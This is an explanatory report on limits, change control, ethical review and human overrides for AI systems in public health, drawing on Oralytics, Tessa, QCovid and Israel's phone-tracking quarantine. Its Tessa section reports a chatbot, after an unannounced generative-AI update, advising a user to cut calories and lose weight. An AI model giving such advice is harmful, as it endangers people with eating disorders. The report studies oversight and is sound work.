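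C is a penalty for sending too many prompts, and it is zero when the algorithm sends nothing. When the algorithm sends a prompt, one penalty applies if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of brushing and received prompts at more than about half of recent decision times. Another applies to anyone who has received prompts at more than about 80% of recent decision times. These penalties discourage prompts but don't rule them out. If a penalty were 20 seconds, a prompt expected to add 30 seconds of brushing would still have a net gain of 10 seconds.

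The researchers chose the penalty sizes that led to the best brushing in simulations. People's annoyance therefore counts only if it makes them brush less well later, even if they hate the prompts. Nobody in the two earlier studies the researchers used, with 32 and 13 people, had received any messages, so there was little evidence about annoyance and experts had to set the thresholds by judgement.

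The trial also had a hard constraint. As Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, the algorithm never chose directly between sending and not sending. It set a probability, and a random draw decided:

probability of sending = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

Here s rises from 0 towards 1 with the strength of the evidence that a prompt will help. The probability therefore always lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

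The researchers chose the bounds for statistical reasons, not to protect people from too many messages. To measure the effect of prompts, they needed to send them sometimes and withhold them at other times in every situation. The bounds do not cap the number of prompts. A person whose probability stayed at 0.8 for a week would have a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of receiving all 14 possible prompts. A limit of, say, ten a week would require a separate rule.

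### Checking that the limits hold

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) monitored fidelity, meaning whether the system did what the trial's plan described. They sort faults into three levels. Red faults harm participants' experience or the usefulness of the data. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. Green faults need a written record so that later analysis can allow for them. Automatic emails alerted the developers to many faults, but staff checked for red faults by hand because the team had too little time to automate those checks.

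The system also had three fallbacks. Every morning it prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's time in the trial, and the phone stored the latest copy. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5. If a participant's data were faulty, the algorithm left those data out of its next update. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that all three fallbacks were used. The learning service failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones used the stored schedules.

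The checks on prompt numbers and sending probabilities never found a violation, but the 70-day limit on messaging did fail. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, excluded ten of the 79 participants from their analysis because faulty synchronisation had led to messages outside that period. The list of red faults for Oralytics covered a week with no prompts, a week with a prompt at every opportunity, and a failure to save data. None of these checks would detect a message sent on the wrong date.

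The severity labels had problems too. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled, because a coordinating program had sent blank schedules to some phones. The team recorded this as a green fault, a category meant for events with no immediate effect on participants. In MiWaves, a similar trial of an app to reduce cannabis use, a mix-up on the first day gave some participants decisions meant for others, which the team classed as yellow. Both labels seem to reflect which part of the software was affected more than what happened to participants.

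The algorithm appeared to learn. Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations and compared the real results with 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not seem to help in the morning when someone already brushed well, had received several prompts and had opened the app. In another situation, an apparent benefit was probably due to chance. Everyone in the trial received the app, so the trial cannot show how people would have brushed without it.

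The timing of prompts was a simpler problem. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the system used those times throughout. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

In a new randomised trial, the system now sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5, and the algorithm adapts only the time. The trial plans to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to its listing on DecenTrialz. The algorithm predicts when a person will brush and sends the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, the chosen time fell within three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the periods when they brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times they had given themselves. It is too early to say whether this improvement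 in timing leads to better brushing.

### The Tessa chatbot

Limits can also disappear after launch. Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Researchers had written its content to improve body image and prevent eating disorders. It led users through set topics with prepared replies, so it could respond clumsily but could not compose new advice. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

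In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The chatbot could then write answers that no expert had seen. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told NPR in June 2023 that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the change was part of the company's contract with NEDA.

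The problem became public on 29 May 2023, when Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who once had an eating disorder, reported on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried the chatbot and published similar replies. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, shortly before its human helpline was due to close. The charity said that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that it had not seen such replies before.

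Tessa's main limit had been that it could give only prepared replies, and a software update removed that limit. The update also undermined the evidence for the chatbot, because the women in the trial had used the scripted version, not the one in use in 2023.

### Change control

Under change control, no change takes effect until someone responsible has assessed and approved it. For a service like Tessa, the contract would require the supplier to describe each change in advance. The charity would then decide whether the change affected any limit, test the new version, and approve or refuse it. The supplier would keep the old version ready in case the new one failed. Pan and colleagues also recommend keeping logs of versions, sources and human overrides, so that investigators can tell which version gave a harmful answer.

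The tests should include questions that the system must not answer freely, such as "How can I lose weight quickly?" for an eating disorder charity. Staff should repeat the tests on a schedule as well as after announced changes, because a supplier may not mention an update or may rent its language model from another company that changes the model.

A learning system changes all the time, so nobody can approve every adjustment. The Oralytics researchers instead registered the procedure for making adjustments before the trial and kept it fixed, while the numbers in the model changed every Sunday as new data arrived. Thongprayoon and colleagues prefer a stricter approach for high-risk clinical systems, in which developers retrain the model away from patients and evaluate it before release. They consider unrestricted learning during live use unlikely to be appropriate in such systems.

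Change control can delay urgent repairs. The MiWaves team corrected its mix-up of participants within a day, and a slow approval process would have left people with the wrong decisions for longer. An emergency route with a full review afterwards can avoid this delay, provided that suppliers do not use it for ordinary upgrades.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

An adaptive system is useful because it can find patterns that its designers did not expect, but every limit rules out some of what it might find. In Oralytics, for example, the lower bound made the algorithm send a prompt at least 20% of the time, even when it had learned that a prompt was unlikely to help. Tessa's scripted version could not answer many reasonable questions, which is presumably why a supplier would want to add generative AI.

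The effect of a limit on results varies a great deal, however, and planners can often estimate it by running a simulation with and without the limit. Trella and colleagues compared the shared model used in Oralytics with a separate model for each participant. In simulations, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with the personal ones, so giving up that form of personalisation did not reduce brushing quality. In the home-visit example, a minimum for group B improved the result because the objective was flawed.

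Designers can also choose which parts of a system can adapt. The new Oralytics trial fixes how often people receive prompts on average, which affects how much the app bothers them. The algorithm can adjust only the timing, where a mistake does little harm. Similarly, a scripted chatbot could use AI to recognise a question and then give an answer written by an expert.

The objection is strongest against rules that nobody revisits. The brushing times that participants entered at the start of the first trial were also fixed, and as a result nearly half the prompts in the periods studied came too late. Change control should therefore include regular reviews of whether to loosen a limit, and any loosening should be tested like any other change.

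## Who reviews the ethics of a public health AI system, and what can a review change?

Ethical review is meant to catch programmes that stay within every limit their designers set but still burden people who gain nothing from them. Reviewers examine a system's purpose, burdens, fairness and justification, and can require changes or refuse approval. Health departments can often use a new AI system on a whole population without the kind of review a hospital needs before testing a new drug on patients.

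### Why so many systems escape review

Ethics committees mainly review research, but much public health work counts as practice, surveillance or service improvement. In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal rule on research with people, covers investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The current version excludes certain surveillance work that would otherwise fit that definition.

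The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the exclusion in draft guidance dated November 2018. To qualify, an activity must be public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, supports or authorises. It must also be limited to what the authority needs to detect, monitor or investigate a possible health problem. Contractors count as part of the authority, so a company's work running an outbreak-detection model for a state health department could qualify. No ethics committee has to confirm that a project meets these conditions.

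Other public health work can fall outside the rule without using the exclusion. HHS notes that public health activities such as health messages and vaccination campaigns may be neither research nor surveillance. The same would often be true of a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines. According to SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research protections, a project that misses the surveillance exclusion and meets the definition of research needs review by an ethics committee, unless an exemption applies.

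Canada has traditionally made a similar distinction, requiring formal review only for research. In *What makes public health studies ethical?*, Willison, Ondrusek and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody has found a good way to separate research from practice. People have tried using an activity's purpose, how quickly its evidence leads to action, the legal authority behind it, how far it departs from usual practice, and whether participants benefit directly. None of these tests works well, because a programme evaluation and a research study can use the same methods and expose people to the same risks.

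India has its own rules, but under the American definition, the seven-week study of the call list for mothers there would count as research because researchers designed it to produce general knowledge. The routine service that followed would probably count as practice. A committee would then review the algorithm's use in the study but not in the service, which reached far more mothers.

*Perceptions of cancer risk communication in individuals with overweight or obesity* (2025) suggests that institutions may not regard informing the public as an intervention, and so may underestimate its effects. A team that sees its chatbot as an improved leaflet is therefore unlikely to ask an ethics committee to review it.

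### Who could review them

Several kinds of body could fill the gap, but their powers differ greatly.

| Body | What triggers a review | Strongest power | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | A project counts as research | Refusing approval, so that the study cannot start | Programmes classed as practice |
| Health system's AI committee | Staff want to use an AI tool | Keeping the tool out of use, or withdrawing it | AI hidden inside other products |
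| Algorithmic impact assessment | A regulator, funder or data holder demands one | Whatever that body can withhold, such as money or data | Effects that nobody predicted |
| Professional association | A practitioner asks for help | Advice | Teams that do not ask |

Willison and colleagues describe how Public Health Ontario, a Canadian government agency, stopped trying to separate research from other work and put all its evidence-generating projects through one ethics review process, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. Reviewers use ten questions based on Canada's national policy for research ethics. An AI system that learns from people's responses would seem to fall under this process, but a fixed chatbot that nobody evaluates might not, because it generates no evidence.

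UW Health, the health system of the University of Wisconsin, has a central committee that oversees its AI tools. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) explains that UW Health set up the committee because separate working groups had examined each tool, leaving nobody with a view of all the tools in use. Anyone who wants to introduce a tool completes the first part of a form and brings it to the committee. The committee then appoints a sub-committee, which tests the tool on UW Health's own patients, completes the form and monitors the tool after launch.

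The committee covers tools that affect clinical care, including those that allocate beds or staff, but not purely financial models. It works with the university's research ethics committee so that every AI application comes under one of the two. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is weak where a supplier builds AI into a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm.

One of UW Health's principles requires clinicians to check whether a model predicts the right thing for its intended use. That check could have revealed the flaw in the American algorithm that used spending as a measure of sickness. A committee that asked only whether the algorithm predicted spending accurately would probably have approved it.

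An algorithmic impact assessment is a written account, prepared before a system launches, of whom it may affect and how. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published a design for one that the National Health Service (NHS) planned to pilot with developers seeking access to a national collection of medical images. Developers would describe possible harms, discuss them with patients and the public, and submit the results to the committee that decided on access. The assessment would bind only developers who need the data, so a company with its own images could ignore it.

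The Australian Health Promotion Association's (AHPA) *Ethical Support Process* tells practitioners that they usually need ethical approval for evaluation and research but not for quality assurance, such as collecting satisfaction surveys. Many small organisations have no committee to apply to, so AHPA is piloting a gentler form of review, in which it gives a few of them ethical advice. This advice can help staff who want to improve a project, but it cannot stop a project from going ahead. AHPA hopes to develop a way to oversee projects that lack access to a committee.

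### Kass's six questions, applied to the town

The bioethicist Nancy Kass published a framework for public health programmes in 2001 that reviewers still use. *Hidden Costs of the COVID-19 Pandemic Response* lists its six questions in order. They suit the AI plan for the deprived town better than a standard research form because they concern a programme's effects on a whole community.

1. **What are the programme's public health goals?** "Better health" could mean lower blood pressure, safer housing or less racist violence. Reviewers would ask which of these the plan aims at. The AI estimated residents' diets from their shopping, so it may have much more to say about food than about the closure of the main employer.

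2. **How effective is the programme in achieving its goals?** The AI has processed every published study on behaviour change, but those studies mostly concern people in other places. Reviewers could ask for the evidence behind each measure and require a trial in a few streets first. The professional's difficulty in understanding the plan matters less here, since a trial can show whether a measure works even if nobody can explain why the AI chose it.

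3. **What are the known or potential burdens?** Kass distinguishes risks to privacy, to liberty and to justice, according to *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health*. Legal records could reveal an old conviction, and shopping records could reveal a pregnancy. Even voluntary health education can stigmatise the people it targets, so repeated messages about obesity could harm the town's reputation and its residents' self-respect.

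4. **Can the programme reduce these burdens, or are there alternatives?** The team could run the AI with and without the legal and shopping records and compare the two plans. If they were almost the same, there would be no case for collecting those records. Reviewers could also ask whether a survey of residents would produce an equally good plan.

5. **Is the programme implemented fairly?** Residents without a smartphone or fitness tracker produce no activity data, so the plan may overlook them. They may also be older or poorer than average. Reviewers could require staff to gather information about these residents in another way.

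6. **How can the benefits and burdens be fairly balanced?** All the residents give up privacy, but only some will receive help. The supplier may gain a tested product and the philanthropist a good reputation. Reviewers could insist that residents control any later use of their data, or refuse the plan if the benefits go mainly to outsiders.

The fourth question is the most likely to lead to a change in a system, because the team can answer it with a test and act on the result. The sixth depends most on judgement, so two careful committees could answer it differently. *The ethics of community water fluoridation* (2025) warns against applying such frameworks rigidly, and a committee that used the six questions as a checklist could approve almost anything.

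The timing of a review matters as much as its questions. In the scenario, the AI collects records for six months before it produces a plan, so a committee that first met to discuss the plan would be too late to protect anyone's privacy. The committee needs to consider burdens and alternatives before data collection starts, and effectiveness once there are results. *Hidden Costs of the COVID-19 Pandemic Response* likewise recommends asking such questions before, during and after a programme.

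Public Health Ontario's ten questions cover many of the same issues but deal more directly with residents' part in the decision. They include whether individual consent is feasible and whether community engagement is warranted. Asking everyone in a town for consent may be impractical, so Willison and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving notice with a right to opt out, or consulting a representative sample. The professional in the scenario has not given residents notice or consulted a sample of them.

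### From answers to a decision

Kass's questions do not include a rule for what to do when the answers are mixed. Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health*, propose a risk-and-ethics matrix that turns reviewers' judgements into one of four outcomes. They designed it for videos such as an AI-generated doctor explaining an operation, so it would need some adaptation for other public health systems.

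Reviewers first list the ways the system could cause harm. After allowing for any safeguards, they rate each harm's likelihood from rare to likely and its severity from negligible to catastrophic. The worst credible harm determines whether the overall risk is low, moderate, high or extreme. Reviewers then give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A total of 7 or 8 is high, 4 to 6 is medium, and 3 or less is low.

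| Outcome | When it applies | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | Low risk and a high ethics score | Disclosure that the content is AI-generated, routine quality checks |
| Permit with oversight | Moderate risk with a medium or high score, or low risk with a medium score | Human involvement, records for auditors, incident reports, approval for a limited time |
| Restrict or redesign | High risk, or a low score without deliberate deception | A narrower use, stronger safeguards, then a pilot and a new score |
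| Prohibit | Extreme risk, or a low score with deliberate deception or manipulation | Removal, and legal action if needed |

The plan for the town might score 0 for autonomy, because residents cannot opt out, and 1 for each of the other principles. Its total would be 3, so reviewers would send it back for redesign. If the team told residents about the system and let them choose whether to take part, the autonomy score could rise to 2 and the total to 5. Reviewers could then permit the plan with oversight if the risk was no more than moderate.

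Adding up the points can hide a failure on one principle, however. A system that scored 0 for autonomy and 2 for everything else would total 6, so reviewers could permit it at low or moderate risk. In the scoring guide, a 0 for autonomy can mean that the system misleads people about who is speaking to them. Hu and Jiang separately require disclosure for every video that patients see, which should catch such a case, but the score alone would not. A safer rule would send back any system that scored 0 on any principle.

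The boundaries are also less firm than they appear in the table. One of Hu and Jiang's examples is a therapy in which a grieving patient watches a synthetic likeness of a dead relative. They rate its risk as "moderate to high" and give it a medium ethics score, then permit it with oversight in specialist settings. Under their own rules, a high risk should lead to restriction or redesign. They say they want consistent and defensible decisions more than numerical precision, but the example shows how reviewers could reach the outcome they prefer.

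The matrix assesses one use of AI at a time. Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026), in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, ask instead whether a public health agency is able to manage all the systems it uses. They identify four areas in which it needs to be competent:

- strategic governance, so that each system serves the agency's aims and someone is in charge of it
- care of data and infrastructure
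- participation, equity and public engagement
- oversight throughout a system's life, including its retirement

An agency could do well in the first three areas and still keep a failing system running because nobody had the job of switching it off. Nine experts rated the framework on a relevance index, which is the proportion of experts who considered an item quite or highly relevant. All four areas scored at least 0.85, above the usual threshold of 0.80. The experts thought the framework covered the right subjects, but their ratings don't show that agencies following it make better decisions. Zahid and colleagues say it still needs testing in real agencies.

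### Does review change anything?

By 2022, UW Health's committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The tool it did not deploy had performed poorly before reaching patients. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" for tools that worked but were no longer needed. One retired tool had predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the department increased its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction.

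The committee therefore stopped one weak tool, a modest result. It may also have improved others before approving them, but the published totals do not show this. Liao and colleagues helped to run the system they describe, and they had no similar hospital without a committee for comparison.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. Studies may have failed to mention oversight that took place, so this finding does not support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch. However, the published accounts give other hospitals no model to copy.

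Guidance for developers has the same gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating software that supports clinical decisions. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in monitoring after the product was on the market.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, although most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), found little direct evidence about monitoring in live use. The best evidence came from a few studies in wealthy countries, especially in radiology. These findings concern clinical care, and public health agencies may do better or worse. But the agencies have fewer routine checks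 to rely on, because their systems often serve people who never see a professional.

Monitoring is weak partly because nobody has clearly been given the job. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where organisations have not properly assigned responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system. Agyei proposes that they assign these duties for every stage of a system's life and set up procedures for investigating incidents and compensating or otherwise helping patients. A review committee could apply this immediately by refusing to approve any system without a named person responsible for checking it after launch.

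None of this research compares people's health in programmes with and without ethical review, so the case for review rests partly on reasoning. The clearest example of outside scrutiny changing a system came from researchers rather than a committee. After Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the American spending algorithm, its manufacturer worked with them on a better target for it to predict. The researchers had no authority over the company, but they had the patient records needed to prove the problem. A committee that could refuse approval but had no access to such data might well have missed the bias.

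### Is approval enough?

Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, two American physicians, take the most critical position. In a September 2026 commentary in the *American Journal of Public Health*, they argue that public health systems cannot ethically or responsibly implement industry-driven AI in its current state. According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they see health bodies adopting tools haphazardly and without adequate vetting. They also say that suppliers and the agencies that buy from them often play down the risks. They worry most about groups poorly represented in existing data, such as homeless people, undocumented families and rural residents.

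Adirim and Molten accept that AI could improve surveillance and prevention, and they call for stronger governance, testing in each population and community engagement. Their argument is strongest against commercial products that an agency can neither inspect nor change. It applies less well to Sierra Leone's medicine allocation system, which the government tested before extending it. That system also appears to have got more medicines to patients, and stopping it until governance improved would have delayed that benefit.

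Other writers want to build ethics into the delivery of programmes. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, point out that clinical ethics usually concerns an identifiable patient, whereas public health decisions affect varied groups whose interests may conflict. They favour practical tools and legal frameworks matched to the level of risk. Public Health Ontario's staff are similarly meant to use the ten questions throughout a project, from setting its objectives to reporting its findings. Willison and colleagues hope this will lead professionals to take responsibility for ethical problems instead of merely complying with an outside committee.

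This approach can catch problems early, while they are easy to fix. Its weakness is that people judge their own work. The Stanford team that designed the vaccine formula presumably thought it was fair, and colleagues with the same assumptions might have agreed. Public Health Ontario reduces this risk by also requiring an ethics officer to screen every new evaluation that involves people.

Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* that an AI system can be safe, effective, legal and approved by a hospital's committee, yet still lack legitimacy if the people it affects had no chance to shape or challenge its use. For example, software that sorts referrals by urgency needs a definition of urgency. A regulator may check the software's accuracy, and a committee may check that it fits the hospital's procedures, without either taking responsibility for justifying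 that definition to patients. Liu and Liu call this an "unclaimed decision".

They cite two British cases. England's care.data programme planned to collect patients' records from family doctors. Its supporters claimed a public benefit, but public engagement was poor and the safeguards were weak. The Royal Free hospital trust in London shared patient data with the AI company DeepMind, which raised concerns about transparency and accountability. In both cases, a useful purpose did not settle whether the institutions were entitled to use people's records in this way.

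Liu and Liu propose three minimum conditions that an auditor could check:

- People can find out that the institution is using the system.
- Those affected have a say before the institution fixes the conditions of use.
- A named person or body outside the team running the system can trigger a review in circumstances defined beforehand.

They would also let representatives of the people affected require the institution to reconsider or pause a system that has serious effects or that people cannot realistically avoid. Individual patients would not each have a veto, and majority support could not override protections against discrimination.

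Under these conditions, the town's residents could influence the choice of records and goals before the AI started work, and their representatives might be able to stop it later. But Liu and Liu's proposals come from political theory and have not yet been shown to improve decisions. Consulting the public can also produce results that ethicists do not expect. Liu and Liu cite two 18-member British citizens' juries that each met for five days and preferred accuracy to explainability in the health care examples they considered. HL-PIVOT's recommendation that AI should always give a rationale may therefore matter more to professionals than to some members of the public.

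Approval by a regulator leaves even more questions open. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and three had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some manufacturers may have unpublished evidence, but a health department that treated clearance as proof of benefit would usually be relying on evidence the public cannot see.

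### Delay, and review as cover

Reviews take time, and delay can harm people who would have benefited. HHS says it excludes surveillance from the research rules for this reason, because it does not want the rules to impede an authority's work. *Ethics and health promotion practice* (2016), a study of organisations in Western Australia, found that health promotion practitioners lacked time and resources for formal review and did not see it as part of their core business. In later guidance, AHPA acknowledges that the process can seem "long, technical and scary".

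Whether to delay a programme for review depends largely on how long it will run. Suppose a programme would help 100 people a week for 100 weeks, but has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that halves its benefit. Without a review, it would help 9,500 people on average. A four-week review that found and fixed any flaw would leave 96 weeks at full benefit, enough to help 9,600. In an eight-week outbreak, the same programme would help 760 people on average without a review and 400 with one. A long-running service should therefore normally wait for its review, while an emergency response may have to start first. The case for waiting is stronger if a flaw could also injure people.

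Organisations can also shorten the wait for ethical review. Public Health Ontario developed a screening tool that lets an ethics officer handle projects with minimal and well-understood risks. The agency has also begun to approve standard procedures for routine evaluations in advance. Willison and colleagues had not yet evaluated either measure when they described them. Hu and Jiang would allow a faster review for low-risk videos that closely follow an approved format, and keep full panel discussion for new or sensitive uses. For emergencies, an agency could agree on the main safeguards beforehand and review the system once it is running, as long as it sets a date for that review.

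An organisation can misuse ethical review by choosing friendly reviewers, asking them only about minor details and then describing the system as ethically approved. Consultation can be misused in the same way. Liu and Liu warn that participation without substantive safeguards can create an appearance of legitimacy while harmful choices remain poorly justified. AHPA's guidance lists external validation and the option to publish among the benefits of approval. Both are legitimate benefits, but a team that seeks approval mainly for them has little reason to welcome difficult questions.

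Making a superficial review harder to pass off as a thorough one is more useful than abolishing review, which would leave the organisation facing no questions at all. Liu and Liu propose that institutions publish their reasons, any dissent and reviewers' conflicts of interest. Hu and Jiang propose making some approvals temporary and requiring a new review after a material change, such as an update to the model. Under such a rule, adding generative AI to the Tessa chatbot should have triggered a new review.

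## How does an override work, and who may use it?

An override is a human decision that replaces, reverses or halts a system's output. It lets someone act on problems that ethical reviewers didn't know about when they met. Months after the review, for example, a nurse may find a wrong entry, or a manager may notice that a whole district has dropped off a call list.

### One case, one rule or the whole system

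A case override changes a single decision. A rule override changes a threshold, data source or other rule that produces many decisions. A shutdown stops the whole system.

| | Case override | Rule override | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The worker or clinician who deals with the person | A named programme manager, with clinical and technical advice | The head of the agency, or an outside body such as a court |
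| What they must see | The person's record and the data behind the decision | Results by group, and the reasons for past case overrides | The system's overall harm and benefit, and the state of the fallback |
| How fast it must act | Before the decision takes effect | Before the system produces its next batch | At once for dangerous advice, or over weeks for an orderly closure |
| Fallback | The worker's own judgement | The previous rule, or a simpler one | Staff, a simple list or another service |
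| What to record | Who changed what, when and why | The old and new rules, and everyone affected | The reason, who took over, and the conditions for restarting |

Rule overrides matter most in public health, where the fault usually lies in the rule. Suppose a rule wrongly excludes 10,000 people. Correcting their records at 50 a day would take staff 200 working days, and the system might exclude the same people again in its next batch. Changing the rule once could restore them all.

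A bad change to a rule can also harm thousands of people at once, so any rule change needs a test on past records and approval from a second person. A health worker should be able to correct a single entry without either.

### QCovid and the shielding list

Two pandemic programmes show how overrides work when automated systems make decisions about very large numbers of people, although both used simpler technology than most current AI.

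During the pandemic, England's health service kept a list of people at high risk from covid and advised them to "shield" by taking extra precautions such as staying at home. At first it identified them by medical condition. In February 2021 it used QCovid, a statistical model from a team led by the University of Oxford, to add more people to the list. The model estimated a person's risk from age, sex, ethnicity, weight, illnesses and other factors.

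NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* explains that the Chief Medical Officer and senior clinicians chose two thresholds: a 0.5% risk of catching covid and dying of it, and ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, added people above these thresholds directly to the list to save time and spare general practitioners (GPs) work. According to Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, this added 1.7 million people, and the health service asked GPs to prioritise 820,000 of them for vaccination.

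GPs and hospital specialists had a strong power to override the model in individual cases. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021) told clinicians that they could add or remove a patient at any time and use a version of the model to check individual results. Their earlier decisions also stood, because NHS Digital did not assess anyone whom a clinician had already taken off the list or rated as low or medium risk. Without such protection, a system can undo a human correction the next time it runs.

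But GPs could not change the rule and could only correct its results one patient at a time. The national data behind it sometimes did not distinguish diabetes from gestational diabetes, a form that develops in pregnancy and can end after the birth. Pulse's *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid* reported that some young, healthy women were therefore advised to shield. A woman with no other significant condition could ask her GP to remove her from the shielding list if her body mass index was between 16 and 41 and a blood test in the past year had ruled out diabetes.

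Missing data raised a similar problem. If a record lacked a BMI, the system used a value of 31, which counts as obese. If it lacked an ethnicity, the system used the one with the highest risk. About 430,000 patients had at least one such default. The Department of Health and Social Care chose these defaults as a precaution, and NHS Digital thought it highly unlikely that a single default would put anyone over the threshold. A GP who found the defaults excessive could correct only individual patients. At five minutes each, checking all 430,000 would have taken almost 36,000 hours. One GP in York found 110 seemingly healthy people who had been added, according to a news report republished by Patient Safety Learning, but removing them would not have helped patients elsewhere.

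It is unclear how often GPs used their power. NHS Digital's account gives no figure for how many people asked to leave the list or how many people GPs removed. An unsigned analysis of the weekly data, *Number of people added by QCOVID by week*, found that the number added by the model stayed fairly stable from 22 February to the end of March 2021, which is weak evidence that removals were rare. Even rare removals would not show that the list was accurate, because patients had little reason to object to an earlier vaccine and advice they could ignore, and GPs had little time to check.

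*QCovid algorithm*, an official transparency record from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, names the official responsible for the project and describes a formal procedure for requesting changes, so there was someone responsible for overriding a rule and a formal way to request it. The entry on appeals is much less detailed, telling patients to discuss their results with their clinician and then consult the guidance pages. According to the same record, none of the hazards in the safety log had occurred. One of them was that poor coding would wrongly place someone above the threshold, which seems to have happened to some of the women with past gestational diabetes.

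### Quarantine by phone tracking

Israel's programme issued legal orders, so its mistakes did more harm. In March 2020 the government authorised the General Security Service (Shin Bet) to use phone data to find people who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of a covid patient. The Health Ministry then texted these people, who had to quarantine for two weeks or face heavy fines or jail.

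The government paused the tracking in June and resumed it in July. In the first week, 70,949 people received a message ordering them to quarantine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*. About a third of them appealed through a ministry hotline. The ministry released 54% of those who appealed, or about 12,000 people, which was roughly one in six of everyone ordered to quarantine that week.

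Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, found a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*, the comptroller reports that the ministry accepted about 62% of objections to quarantine orders between 1 July and 26 August 2020. It rejected about 13% and closed the rest for various reasons.

The high success rate of appeals suggests that the tracking made many mistakes. Phone data may not show, for example, that two people were on different floors of a building. But ministry staff may also have accepted claims they could not check, and people with a good case were probably more likely to appeal. The success rate therefore can't show how many unappealed orders were wrong.

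Test results also suggested a problem with the rule, because contacts located by the security service tested positive far less often than those found by interviewing patients. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, the security service had located 499,577 contacts by 3 August, and about 3.5% of them tested positive. The figure for contacts found through interviews was about 24%. The security service later reported an improvement to 4.6%, and the ministry calculated 7.3% after removing family members and duplicates. A contact who stays healthy was not necessarily quarantined in error, since quarantine is a precaution.

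The comptroller told the security service to study the appeals for signs that faults in its tool had led it to identify the wrong people. Studying appeals in this way can turn case overrides into a rule override. Each successful appeal frees one person, but the recorded reasons for a thousand appeals may show, for example, that most of the mistakes come from apartment blocks. Someone can then change the rule there.

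### Decisions that cannot be undone

Staff can delete a queued message before it does any harm, but they can't always reverse the harm from a missed cancer screening. If the programme invites the person a year later, a tumour may already have spread.

Many decisions are only partly reversible. Under Israeli law, people who appealed had to stay isolated until they received a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2021). Someone who won on the tenth day of a 14-day quarantine was spared only the last four days. In England, a person wrongly told to shield could ignore the advice at once, but a dose of vaccine given to a healthy 30-year-old was no longer available for someone at greater risk.

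An override prevents harm only if it is fast enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time until harm

Suppose a system draws up a list on Monday and sends messages on Thursday. If staff take two days to notice a fault and two more to decide what to do, the messages will already have gone out. The programme can avoid this by deciding faster or holding the messages for longer, but both depend on somebody noticing the fault.

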